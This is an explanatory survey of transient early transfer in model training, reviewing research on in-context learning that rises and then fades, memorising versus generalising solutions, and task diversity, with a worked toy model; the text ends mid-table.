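# Early transfer to unseen tasks during training, and how to tell it from learned generalisation

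## What early transfer to unseen tasks is

Early transfer, in machine learning, is better-than-chance performance on unseen tasks in the first part of a model's training. It sometimes lasts, but in other cases the model's score on unseen tasks rises, peaks and then falls to chance or below. The ordinary training record doesn't show this decline, because the model's error on its training tasks falls steadily throughout. A researcher who stops training near the peak therefore has a model that seems to handle new tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned anything general, and the question is hard to settle because quite different processes can produce the same early rise.

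Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model therefore makes different predictions after 1,000 steps than after 100,000. To compare them, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on the same questions. They can then plot the score against training time.

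*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases of dipping, in which a learner's performance improves and then worsens permanently. This older kind of curve looks similar to one showing early transfer, but its horizontal axis is the size of the training set, so each point is a new learner trained on more data. Early transfer concerns a single model at successive moments in training, so results about dipping do not automatically apply to it.

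### Held-out tasks and chance level

Most tests of a model use held-out examples, which are new instances of a task the model trained on. In *Reason to Rote*, for instance, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and tested them on 10,000 others.

A held-out task is one that never appears in training. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, used an example small enough to test completely. Each scene contains a left object and a right object, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, which makes 256 possible scenes. A question asks for the colour or the shape of one of the objects. Ootani trained very small transformers (the neural-network design behind current language models) on three of the four kinds of question, leaving out the shape of the right object. The models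 were therefore trained on shape questions about the left object and colour questions about the right object. The held-out task requires them to combine the two by giving the right object's shape in all 256 scenes.

Chance level is the score expected from guessing without using the question. It is 25% for Ootani's four shapes and 50% for a choice between two names. When the model predicts a number, the usual comparison is the error from always giving the same answer, such as zero. A model with no information would score at chance, so one that reliably scores below chance must be responding to something in the question, but in the wrong way.

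Early transfer is a score above chance level on held-out tasks in the first part of training, whatever causes it. Transient transfer is early transfer that later disappears while performance on the training tasks holds steady or improves. The last condition excludes models that lose performance on all tasks at once because training went wrong.

### Ways of answering

A model can get an answer from its input or from its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a training task that could be solved either way. Each input contains eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth without a label. Every picture keeps the same label throughout training, and the eight always include characters of the same class as the ninth. The model can therefore find a match among the eight and copy its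 label. This is in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. The model can also ignore the examples and use associations that training has stored in its weights, which is in-weights learning. To test which method a checkpoint relied on, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters anew for each input. The stored associations don't help with these labels, so a model can beat 50% only by using the examples.

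Another distinction concerns the range of tasks a model's predictions allow for. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each sequence is generated from a task, which is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each output is the sum of the input's numbers weighted by these coefficients, plus some noise. The model is given a few input-output pairs and predicts the next output. The training set contains a fixed number of tasks, called its task diversity.

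The memorising solution is the best possible predictor if only the training tasks can occur. It compares the examples in the input with every task on its list and predicts with a blend in which the tasks that fit best count most. The generalising solution is the best possible predictor if any task from the whole family can occur. It estimates the eight coefficients afresh from the examples and keeps them close to zero while examples are few. The memorising solution is always somewhat more accurate on the training tasks, though the gap shrinks as the list grows, and it is less accurate on other tasks. Both solutions are forms of in-context learning because they use the examples in the input. "Memorising" here refers to storing tasks, not answers.

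Task diversity strongly affects whether a model ends up with a specialised or a general solution, and researchers have varied more than the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses a different notion of diversity for linear functions, and reports that as diversity rises, models switch from a solution that works only within the training distribution to one that works across the entire task space. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks during training and found a stronger bias towards generalisation over memorisation.

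### Four shapes of curve

In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and begins to answer unseen ones correctly only after much more training. Singh and colleagues describe the loss of in-context learning in their experiment as in a sense the opposite of grokking.

In that experiment, the score on randomly relabelled rows climbs above 50% and then falls back towards chance, while the training loss goes down throughout. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern when measuring error. With between 16 and 128 training tasks, their models' error on new tasks fell towards that of the generalising solution, then rose to that of the memorising one. With 362 tasks or more, it fell and stayed down.

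Performance can also rise and fall during the training of small language models, though what this means is less certain. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar followed a model of 11.5 million weights trained on a corpus of simple stories. On three of eight tests of sentence structure, the score peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every run. Accuracy at ending a sentence fell from 74% to 24%, and accuracy at ordering adjectives fell from 89% to 64%. Training on the stories exercises these skills, so the rise and fall did not occur on a held-out task.

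A rise above chance followed by a fall below it is harder to document in full. Ootani's models come close. One version received the scene in a scrambled numerical code, and its average score on the held-out question fell from 25.5% early in training to 14.6% at the end, against a chance level of 25%. The final score is well below chance, but the early peak is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Ootani originally claimed early scores as high as 36% for another version, which read the scene as text. That figure averaged each run's best score, which produces a peak even in pure noise. When all runs were measured at the same point in training, the peak was 27%, again compatible with chance, and Ootani withdrew the claim.

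Du and colleagues found that accuracy on some training items rose high and then fell below chance. They gave 5% of the training sums a false answer, wrong in every digit, and tracked how often the model produced the true first digit. By step 4,000 it did so almost every time, although it had never seen the true answers to those sums. After step 5,000 the model began to memorise the false answers, and by the end it reproduced them almost perfectly. It must therefore have produced the true first digit close to 0% of the time, whereas guessing a digit from 2 to 9 would be right one time in eight. Accuracy on held-out sums finished near 100%, so the fall was confined to the items where training rewarded a wrong answer, and held-out accuracy alone would not have shown it.

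The remaining shape is a dip below chance followed by recovery. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The test sentence mentions Mary and John, then has John give a drink to somebody, and the right continuation is Mary. Choosing between the two names, the Pythia model with 160 million weights starts near 50% accuracy, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000, when it usually chooses John, the name that appears twice, and later climbs to almost 100%. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling around the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights also dipped, to 27.7% on average. This is not transient transfer, because nobody had kept such sentences out of Pythia's training text and the model had no early success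 to lose. But it shows that a single checkpoint can mislead, since a model at 31.7% may later become nearly perfect at the task.

### One model, three endings

The following illustration uses invented tasks and is small enough to solve by hand. Each question has a right answer *y*, either +1 or −1. The model sees three signs, each also +1 or −1: a cue *c* and two bits *r* and *s*. A cue is a simple feature that often agrees with the right answer without determining it, and here *c* equals *y* in three questions out of four. The product *rs* equals *y* in every training question, while neither bit alone carries any information about the answer. Write *h* for the product. The model computes

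f = ac + bh

and answers with the sign of *f*. Its two weights, *a* and *b*, start at zero. On one training question in four the cue and the product disagree. Such a question is a conflict item: the cue and the rule give different answers.

Training follows gradient flow, which is step-by-step training with infinitely small steps, on half the mean squared error. Because *h* equals *y* in training, that loss works out as

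L = ½[(1 − b)² − a(1 − b) + a²].

Each weight moves down the slope of *L* at its own speed, *p* for *a* and *q* for *b*:

da/dt = p[(1 − b)/2 − a]

db/dt = q[(1 − b) − a/2]

Let *p* be much larger than *q*, so that the model learns the cue much faster than the product. This difference represents the extra work of combining two bits, and it has some experimental support. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on pictures in which every group of pixels, each worth +1 or −1, had to multiply to +1. The generators' output first obeyed the rule after roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. These results show that products are slow to learn and that larger ones take much longer, but the experiment had no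 single-pixel cue, so it does not directly test whether a model learns a cue faster than a product.

In the illustration, *b* hardly moves at first, while the weight on the cue, *a*, climbs to 1/2 and the loss drops from 1/2 to 3/8. After that, *a* stays close to (1 − b)/2, because the cue becomes less useful as the product accounts for more of the answer. Substituting this into the second equation gives db/dt = ¾q(1 − b), so *b* rises slowly towards 1 and *a* shrinks towards 0. The loss along this path is ⅜(1 − b)². It falls to zero without ever rising, because both weights always move in the direction that lowers it.

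The model's answers change far more abruptly. Where the cue and the product agree, the model gives the answer they share, and on conflict items it gives the answer with the larger weight. The cue's weight, *a*, is larger until the product's weight, *b*, reaches 1/3, when the two are equal. At that point the model switches from always giving the cue's answer, which is right for 75% of the training questions, to always giving the product's answer, which is right for 100%. The loss passes smoothly through 1/6 as this happens.

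We can then test the same model, at the same checkpoints, on held-out tasks. The cue is still right three times in four, but *rs* relates to the answer differently, and we compare three possibilities for how.

| Held-out task | Accuracy while b is below 1/3 | Accuracy afterwards | Half squared error when b is 0.2 | Half squared error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs = y | 75% | 100% | 0.24 | 0 |
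| rs random | 75% | 50% | 0.40 | 1 |
| rs = −y | 75% | 0% | 0.56 | 2 |

The three cases have identical accuracies up to the crossing, so a researcher who finds 75% on the held-out task cannot tell from that number which outcome will follow. Training accuracy does not help, because it is also 75%. The early 75% comes from the cue in all three cases, including the one where the model later reaches perfect accuracy, so lasting success on a held-out task does not prove that the early success had the same source.

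Whether a model has fallen below chance can depend on the measure, and squared error reveals failures here that accuracy misses. Always answering zero gives a half squared error of 0.50 on all these tasks. Where *rs* = −*y*, the model is already doing worse than that by the time *b* is 0.2, although it still gets three answers in four right. Where *rs* is random, the final accuracy is exactly at chance, but the final squared error is double that of always answering zero.

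A small change also produces the dip and recovery. If rs = y still holds on the held-out task but the cue is right only one time in four there, the same model scores 25% and then 100%.

The model is the same in all of these cases, so whether it has learned a rule depends on the family of tasks being considered. A learned rule is a procedure, acquired in training, that gives correct answers across a stated family of tasks, including tasks where simpler cues lead to wrong answers. By the end of training, the model has such a rule for the family in which rs = y, but not for a family that also includes tasks with rs = −y. No amount of further training on the original tasks will produce a rule for that larger family.

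### Four views of the early rise

One view is that the model first learns a general method and later replaces it with one built on stored associations. Another is that early transfer is incomplete memorisation: a model that has learned its training tasks only roughly answers much as a general predictor would, and stops doing so as it learns them more precisely. A third view is that the learner trades fit against complexity, so it favours a simple general solution early and a more complicated, more accurate one after enough training. The most sceptical view is that the early score requires no general rule, only a cue that happens to work on both the training tasks and the held-out tasks, as *c* does in the illustration.

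## The view that a general method is learned and then displaced

On this view, the early score on held-out tasks reflects a general method that the model has learned. The method works out each new task from the examples in the input, and for a while the model uses it on training and held-out tasks alike. A second method forms more slowly but fits the training tasks a little better. Once it has formed, the model uses it instead and fails on held-out tasks, because the second method depends on what the training tasks happened to contain. In the most specific version of this view, a separate circuit (a group of weights that together carry out one computation) implements each method, and the two circuits compete for the same resources inside the network.

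If this view is right, the rise and fall in transfer should be accompanied by other evidence. A checkpoint from near the peak should follow the examples even where they contradict stored associations. Researchers who examine the network's internals should see one mechanism replace another, and they should be able to preserve the general method by removing the later mechanism's advantage over it.

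### How in-context learning fades

The best-known case is the picture-labelling experiment that Singh and colleagues published in 2023. By default, they used 1,600 of the 1,623 handwritten characters in Omniglot, a collection with 20 drawings of each character. Three of the eight labelled pictures show the same character as the unlabelled ninth. Another three show a single different character, so the model can't succeed by copying the most frequent label. Besides the test with random 0 and 1 labels, they ran a test for in-weights learning, which keeps the trained labels but leaves the ninth picture's character out of the first eight. The model then has to get the answer from its weights, and chance accuracy is 1 in 1,600.

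In the default 12-layer model, in-context ability peaked after more than 500,000 training steps. Chan, Santoro and colleagues used the same settings in 2022 but stopped at that point, so they saw no decline. In runs of up to 50 million steps, the ability faded while the in-weights score rose slowly. The model could have kept using in-context learning to get its training answers right, because every training input contained a usable match. It must have stored links between characters and labels rather than whole inputs, since it saw only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁷ possible inputs.

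Making the model deeper did not help. The 18-layer model peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and the decline was about equally steep at every depth. Wider models, which use more numbers to represent each item of the input, peaked higher and declined more gently. Greater width might improve in-context learning directly, or it might leave more room for in-context and in-weights learning to coexist. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained more models on data that only one of the two methods could solve. Width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so they concluded that wider models decline more gently because the two methods compete less. This evidence is indirect, since nobody had yet looked at the mechanisms themselves.

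Training on more characters raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Adding more drawings of each character also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. When some characters were much more common than others, as words are in ordinary text, the peak came far later, and when the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

Singh and colleagues also found the effect when they replaced the drawings with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) used real text to test whether BERT-style language models could infer a word's part of speech from its context. For words about which the model had stored nothing, performance fell to chance after fairly few training steps. A less demanding form of in-context learning declined over a much longer period. Displacement requires something that the weights can store.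 *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which discusses the same switch in another classification task, normally gives each training input its own labelling rule. That makes about 410 million rules, too many for a model to memorise, so in-context learning does not compete with memorisation there.

Singh and colleagues do not report that the score with random 0 and 1 labels ever fell below chance. A stricter test, in an appendix, swaps the trained labels of the two characters in the input, so a model scores 100% if it follows the examples and 0% if it follows its stored associations. With 1,600 characters the score never exceeded 50%, so the examples never outweighed the stored associations on most inputs. With 12,800 characters it rose above 50% and then began to fall, but these runs were too short to show how far it would fall.

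### What takes its place

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a model small enough to analyse in detail. Its two layers consist only of attention heads, which let a transformer draw information from earlier positions in the input. Each input contains two labelled pictures and a third to be labelled, all showing characters from a set of 12,800. The following tests distinguish the possible methods. The scores are what a model would get by using each method perfectly to choose between the two labels in the input.

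| Test | What the input contains | Following the examples | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | A matching character, with labels replaced by 0 and 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Label only | The right label, attached to a different character | 50% | 100% |
| Flipped | Both characters, with their trained labels swapped | 100% | 0% |

The final method was a hybrid: the model evidently takes the two candidate labels from the input and uses its weights to choose between them. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The trained model scored 98.7% on the label-only test, but it almost always failed when the right label was missing from the input. Even in a run 16 times as long, its accuracy without the right label in the input reached only 0.08%, against a chance level of 0.008%. The usual summary, that in-context learning gives way to in-weights learning, is therefore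 slightly wrong for this model, which still depends on the context.

The score on the flipped test, whose pairings never occurred in training, rose above chance (50%) and later fell to 0%, while the score on the label-only test climbed to nearly 100%. The early rise is good evidence for the displacement view. Every flipped input is a conflict item, so a score above 50% means that the model followed the examples more often than the associations it had trained on. The change was gradual, with both methods present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training inputs.

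The two methods share much of their mechanism. In in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each picture to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads find the label whose picture resembles the unlabelled one and copy it to the output. In the hybrid method, the second-layer heads still find a label and copy it, but the first-layer heads attend to the label instead of the picture before it. The match therefore seems to depend on a stored link between the label and the character.

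Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this account by combining layers from different checkpoints. Replacing each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the model's behaviour at any stage after the initial flat period. When they froze the first layer at a chosen point in training, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at that point, however much the second layer trained afterwards. So the switch from one method to the other takes place in the first layer.

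Sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though training eventually discards it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model got stuck and learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of an earlier in-context phase, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a run in which in-context learning had never been useful. Those layers also helped, but only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million inputs into that run. Later ones were too specialised. Once the hybrid method had fully formed, switching to data that allowed in-context learning did not bring it back.

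The hybrid method can form without in-context learning, the general method it displaces. When the researchers blocked the first-layer connections that in-context learning needs, the hybrid method formed on nearly the same schedule. In-context learning also did not depend on the particular heads that the starting weights had favoured. When the researchers retrained the model with the three first-layer heads that had carried in-context learning disabled from the start, it emerged slightly later through other heads.

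Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues condensed their explanation into a small mathematical model. Training adjusts four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, towards target values marked with an asterisk, by reducing the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a mechanism works only when all of its parts are right. In-context learning uses *a*, *b* and *c*, while the hybrid uses *d*, *b* and *c*. The last term penalises having *a* and *d* together. In the simulation, *d* has 160 entries and the other lists have 20 each, so the hybrid is slower to learn.

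The constant μ determines whether the faster method lasts. When in-context learning is perfect, the first bracket equals μ. If μ is above zero, the loss still depends on the error of the hybrid, so training keeps increasing *d*, and as *d* grows, the last term drives *a* to zero. If μ is zero, perfect in-context learning removes the main part of the loss, so increasing *d* has no benefit and the faster method stays.

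The researchers then looked for a change to the real training data with the same effect as setting μ to zero. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas a stored association always leads to the same label. They removed this disadvantage by making the matching picture in the input identical to the picture to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted, and the score on the flipped test went to 100%. With the same change, 12-layer models like those of 2023 showed no sign of decline, although the unmodified large model had not completely lost the ability in the same time either. I think this experiment supports the displacement view better than the others do, because the researchers started from a guess about why the successor replaces in-context learning and showed that removing the cause changes the outcome.

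In-context learning did not persist in every setup. When the researchers added the feedforward layers found in most transformers and used only five drawings per character, it disappeared and later came back, so they restricted their main analysis to attention-only models.

### Sums with unseen rules

The pictures test whether a model can use new labels. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, set a harder problem, in which the model has to infer an arithmetical rule. Every task has the form

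z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The numbers *a* and *b* define the task, and the model never sees them. It sees triples of *x*, *y* and *z* generated with the same *a* and *b*, up to 32 in a sequence, and predicts each *z* from the triples before it. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, for example, the pair (2, 1) gives 11 and the pair (1, 3) gives 18. There are 29² = 841 possible tasks and as many possible pairs of inputs.

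He et al. split both the tasks and the input pairs into training and held-out sets. This gives four kinds of test, and their models ended up in four corresponding conditions. A tick means accuracy of at least 75%.

| Condition | Training tasks, training inputs | Training tasks, new inputs | Held-out tasks, training inputs | Held-out tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | ✓ | | | |
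| In-distribution generalisation | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A model in the second condition would pass an ordinary test on held-out examples. It has learned to do each of its training sums on any input, and it uses the examples it is given to identify which sum applies, so it fails on a new pair of *a* and *b*. Only the last condition requires the model to work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it to unfamiliar numbers.

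He and colleagues could not get these models to learn without balancing the batches, which meant putting every task into each batch equally often and using the same input pairs for all the tasks in a batch. They also chose the training tasks in groups of four so that tasks shared values of *a* or *b*. They compared models with 2, 4 and 6 layers over 200,000 training steps, and found that whether a model could solve held-out tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks. The ability appeared from about 256 training tasks, provided they selected the best checkpoint instead of the last.

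The choice of checkpoint matters because accuracy on held-out tasks with new inputs can rise and then fall during training. He and colleagues found this pattern, averaged over three runs, in 6-layer models trained on 256 tasks with 60% of the input pairs. They write in the main text that shallower models did not show it, but they report in an appendix that 4-layer models could also lose the ability. This decline disappeared with more training tasks or a larger share of the inputs. Chance on these sums is 1 in 29, or about 3.4%, and they do not claim that accuracy fell below it.

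There is good evidence that their successful models had learned general procedures. One procedure uses an example that is a multiple of the new question. If (2, 1) gives 11, then (4, 2) must give 22, whatever *a* and *b* are. The other combines examples. If (1, 3) gives 18, then (3, 4), the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), must give 11 + 18 = 29, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 29. Two-layer models relied on multiples. Four-layer models also used multiples when they had few examples, but learned to combine examples when they had about ten. With long sequences, the four-layer models coped even when around 40% of the example answers were wrong. He and colleagues also found orderly internal structure that matched these procedures, including attention heads that arrange numbers in circles suited to multiplication. This structure deteriorated in models that were trained on fewer tasks and could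 not solve new ones.

The claim about competing circuits has weaker support. He and colleagues call competition the "likely" cause of the rise and fall, citing how error changes as a model sees more examples. With few training tasks, error on a held-out task grows with each example, as expected if the model relies increasingly on the wrong rule from its list. With many training tasks, error shrinks. At 256 tasks, error grows at some points and shrinks at others, which they interpret as two circuits competing. But this is an inference from behaviour. They analysed the internals of 2-layer and 4-layer models that could generalise and compared them with separately trained models that couldn't, so they did not observe one mechanism replacing another inside a 6-layer model as it lost the ability.

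### Are there really two circuits?

A rise and fall in performance on new tasks does not prove that a network contains two circuits. A single mechanism could change gradually and pass through a stage at which it happens to work on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, obtain a rise and fall in models that cannot form circuits. Bayesian accounts, which explain the timing by a shifting balance between fit and complexity, are compatible with two circuits but do not require them. Establishing whether a given network contains two circuits requires intervening on its parts.

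The checkpoint experiments of 2025 do this for picture labelling, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) does it for next-state prediction. Its model reads a sequence drawn from ten possible states, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of these probabilities defines each task. The model can predict the next state by counting which states have followed the current one so far in the sequence, which works for any table. It can also work out which of its stored training tables produced the sequence and look up the answer, which needs a shorter sequence but fails on new tables.

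With few training tables, the model memorised them without ever reaching the counting method. With an intermediate number, it reached the counting method abruptly, then kept lowering its training loss by memorising the training tables, which made it worse on new ones. Gibson and colleagues put this intermediate range at about 94 to about 7,000 tables. The upper figure is extrapolated from how long the counting method lasted, so it's much less certain than the lower one.

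To trace the circuits, they replaced the information carried by one connection at a time with an average over many sequences and measured how far the model's predictions moved. In the counting phase, the second layer attends to earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what came next. In the memorising phase, it spreads its attention across the whole sequence and averages it into a summary, which a later component turns into a prediction. When they inserted the summary of a sequence from one table into the processing of a sequence from another, the model's predictions followed the table that the summary came from. That is hard to explain unless the summary identifies a stored task.

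They also changed the speed of each process. Slowing only the counting circuit roughly doubled the number of training tables needed before it could form. Giving the model each table's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. Both results fit a race between circuits, but they concern whether the general method forms, so they do not directly test why it later disappears.

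Gibson and colleagues disabled the counting circuit by forcing the second layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence. If the network was wide enough, the same four phases of generalising and memorising still appeared, even though their ordinary transformer switches between two circuits. The averaging mechanism can therefore store tables or estimate new ones, depending on the training data and its capacity. This means that the curve alone cannot show whether a transformer has switched circuits, even within a single task.

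Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked out what a race between separate circuits would look like mathematically. In their simplified model, which learns to give items one of two labels, a memorising part and an attention part each compute a score, and the answer depends on the sum. Two numbers describe the attention part: β, which measures how sharply it picks out the matching example, and *w*, which measures how strongly that example's label counts. Early in training they change as

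dw/dt = (m/N)(e^β − kw)

dβ/dt = (m/N)we^β

Here *N* is the number of examples in the input, *k* is a factor between 0 and 1, and *m* is the average probability that the memorising part, on its own, gives to the wrong label. As memorisation improves, *m* falls towards zero and the quantities described by both equations change more slowly. If the model memorises its training items almost perfectly before the attention part starts to improve rapidly, in-context learning never develops. The two parts compete only indirectly, because each reduces the error from which the other could learn.

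More items take longer to memorise, which gives the attention part more time to learn. In Nguyen and Reddy's full transformer, the changeover came at around 10,000 items. Near that number, some runs learned the general method and others memorised, even though they differed only in their random start. The equations assume that the two parts are separate, so the evidence for that assumption is that predictions like this one matched the transformer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a model that switches between an in-context predictor and an in-weights one, and derives conditions under which in-context learning appears and then disappears. Such theories show that competition is enough to produce the curve, but it is still unclear how often competition is the actual cause.

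### Regularisation as a way to keep the general method

If the general method is displaced because its successor has an advantage, changing what training rewards might prevent it. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues tried L2 regularisation, which favours small weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a chosen constant, to the loss. As they increased the constant, the decline of in-context learning became shallower and then stopped appearing within the training they ran. In-weights learning faded instead. They inferred that the general method needs smaller weights than the stored associations do. The remedy works only in a narrow range, though, because with a constant above 0.0001 the decline of in-context learning returned and in-weights learning never developed.

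The penalty's effect also depends on which weights it applies to. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but faded less when they penalised either the layers thought to store associations or the component that processes the pictures. Similarly, Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost in-context learning when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the rest. Once the model has memorised its items, the attention part contributes little to accuracy, and the penalty gradually removes it. Regularisation can therefore preserve or destroy the general method, and a developer who doesn't know which weights implement the method cannot predict which will happen.

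The 6-layer arithmetic models trained by He and colleagues lost the ability to solve held-out tasks even though training used weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, at a setting of 2.0. That setting isn't directly comparable with Singh and colleagues' constant, because the two methods apply the penalty differently. Stopping training near the peak avoids having to choose a penalty, but finding the peak requires held-out tasks.

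## The view that early transfer is incomplete memorisation

The memorising solution gives the lowest possible training loss, because every training input comes from one of the training tasks. Training pushes the weights towards that solution from the first step, so it is puzzling that the model ever improves on held-out tasks.

One explanation of early transfer is that the model only ever learns the memorising solution but learns it in stages, and an unfinished version happens to work on new tasks. Transfer later fades because the memorisation becomes more exact. This explanation is simpler than the displacement view, in which the improvement comes from a separate general method.

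### Two formulas

Linear regression is a good place to test this idea, because both solutions have exact formulas. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the version of the problem that Carroll and colleagues later used. They drew *T* training tasks at random, each a list *w* of *d* coefficients with mean 0 and variance 1. Every sequence has fresh inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with outputs

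yⱼ = w·xⱼ + noise

The dot stands for the weighted sum, and the noise has variance σ², which was 0.25 by default. The default setup also had eight coefficients and up to 16 examples in a sequence. Since no sequence ever repeats, the model can memorise the *T* tasks but not the answers to individual sequences.

Both solutions estimate *w* from the examples and apply the estimate to the new input. The memorising solution is

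w_mem = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_T w_T

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−Eₖ/2σ²)

Here *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th training task, and *E*ᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. The weight *p*ᵢ is the probability that task *i* produced the examples, assuming that one of the *T* tasks did. With many examples and little noise, one task usually gets nearly all the weight.

The generalising solution is ridge regression:

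w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of the matrix *X* are the example inputs, *y* is the list of their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. *X*ᵀ*y* adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its output, and the inverse corrects for how the inputs are spread. The term σ²*I* pulls the estimate towards zero. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

An invented case with one coefficient makes the relation between the two formulas visible. Suppose there are two training tasks, *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. Write *S* for the sum of the products *x*ⱼ*y*ⱼ and *Q* for the sum of the squared inputs. The formulas reduce to

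w_mem = tanh(S/σ²)

w_gen = S/(Q + σ²)

The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so the memorising solution's estimate is nearly always one of its two training tasks. The generalising solution is proportional to *S* for a given set of inputs.

A much simpler predictor multiplies *S* by a constant. With *L* examples and inputs of variance 1, the constant that minimises squared error on the two training tasks is 1/(*L* + 2 + σ²). The table gives the guesses for 16 examples and a noise variance σ² of 0.25, in a typical context where *Q* is 16 and *S* is 16 times the true coefficient.

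| True coefficient | Memorising solution | Generalising solution | Constant times S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.75 |

The constant comes entirely from the two training tasks, yet the simple predictor handles the new tasks far better than the memorising solution does. The simple predictor is the best straight-line approximation to the S-shaped curve, and the line continues past 1. A model that learned the straight part of the curve first and the bends later would therefore generalise and then memorise, while its training loss fell throughout.

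### The number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences for each of many values of *T*. Up to about 64 tasks, the trained model closely matched the memorising solution, performing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where this made it less accurate than it could have been.

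They then trained on more sequences without adding tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra training strengthened memorisation. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it made the model more like ridge regression, although one would expect it to strengthen memorisation there too. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the model performed as well as ridge regression even on new tasks midway between two training tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32. The space of possible tasks grows far faster, so the model cannot be succeeding merely because its training tasks cover that space.

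Raventós and colleagues tracked a smaller, four-layer transformer during training, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They measured the average squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge regression. With few tasks, this difference shrank early in training, then grew as the model approached the memorising solution. The time at which the difference was smallest was proportional to the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled that time. With more than 1,024 tasks, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training.

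*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces this dependence on task diversity in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. During training, the training error falls with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but the test error rises with 10 and falls steadily with 100.

### Learning in order of degree

The theory that Turnbull and Simon propose explains why a model might learn the straight part of the curve first. They replaced the transformer with kernel regression, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input *z* with every training input *z*ₘ:

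f(z) = Σₘ αₘ K(z, zₘ)

The kernel *K* is a fixed measure of similarity, and training sets only the numbers αₘ. Each input is a whole context, written as a single list of the example inputs, their outputs and the new input.

A kernel splits any function into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. After training, the model has recovered roughly the fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of each component, where ζ shrinks as the number of training contexts grows. The model therefore learns components with large eigenvalues first, which is called spectral bias. A component's degree is the number of data values it multiplies together, and in the kernels that Turnbull and Simon studied, components of higher degree have smaller eigenvalues. In the one-coefficient example, *S* multiplies inputs by outputs, and the prediction multiplies *S* by the new input, so the simple predictor has degree three.

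The memorising solution contains only components of odd degree. Turnbull and Simon worked out what each component contributes and which statistic of the training tasks it introduces.

| Degree | Contribution to the prediction | Statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies the average training task and ignores the examples | Mean |
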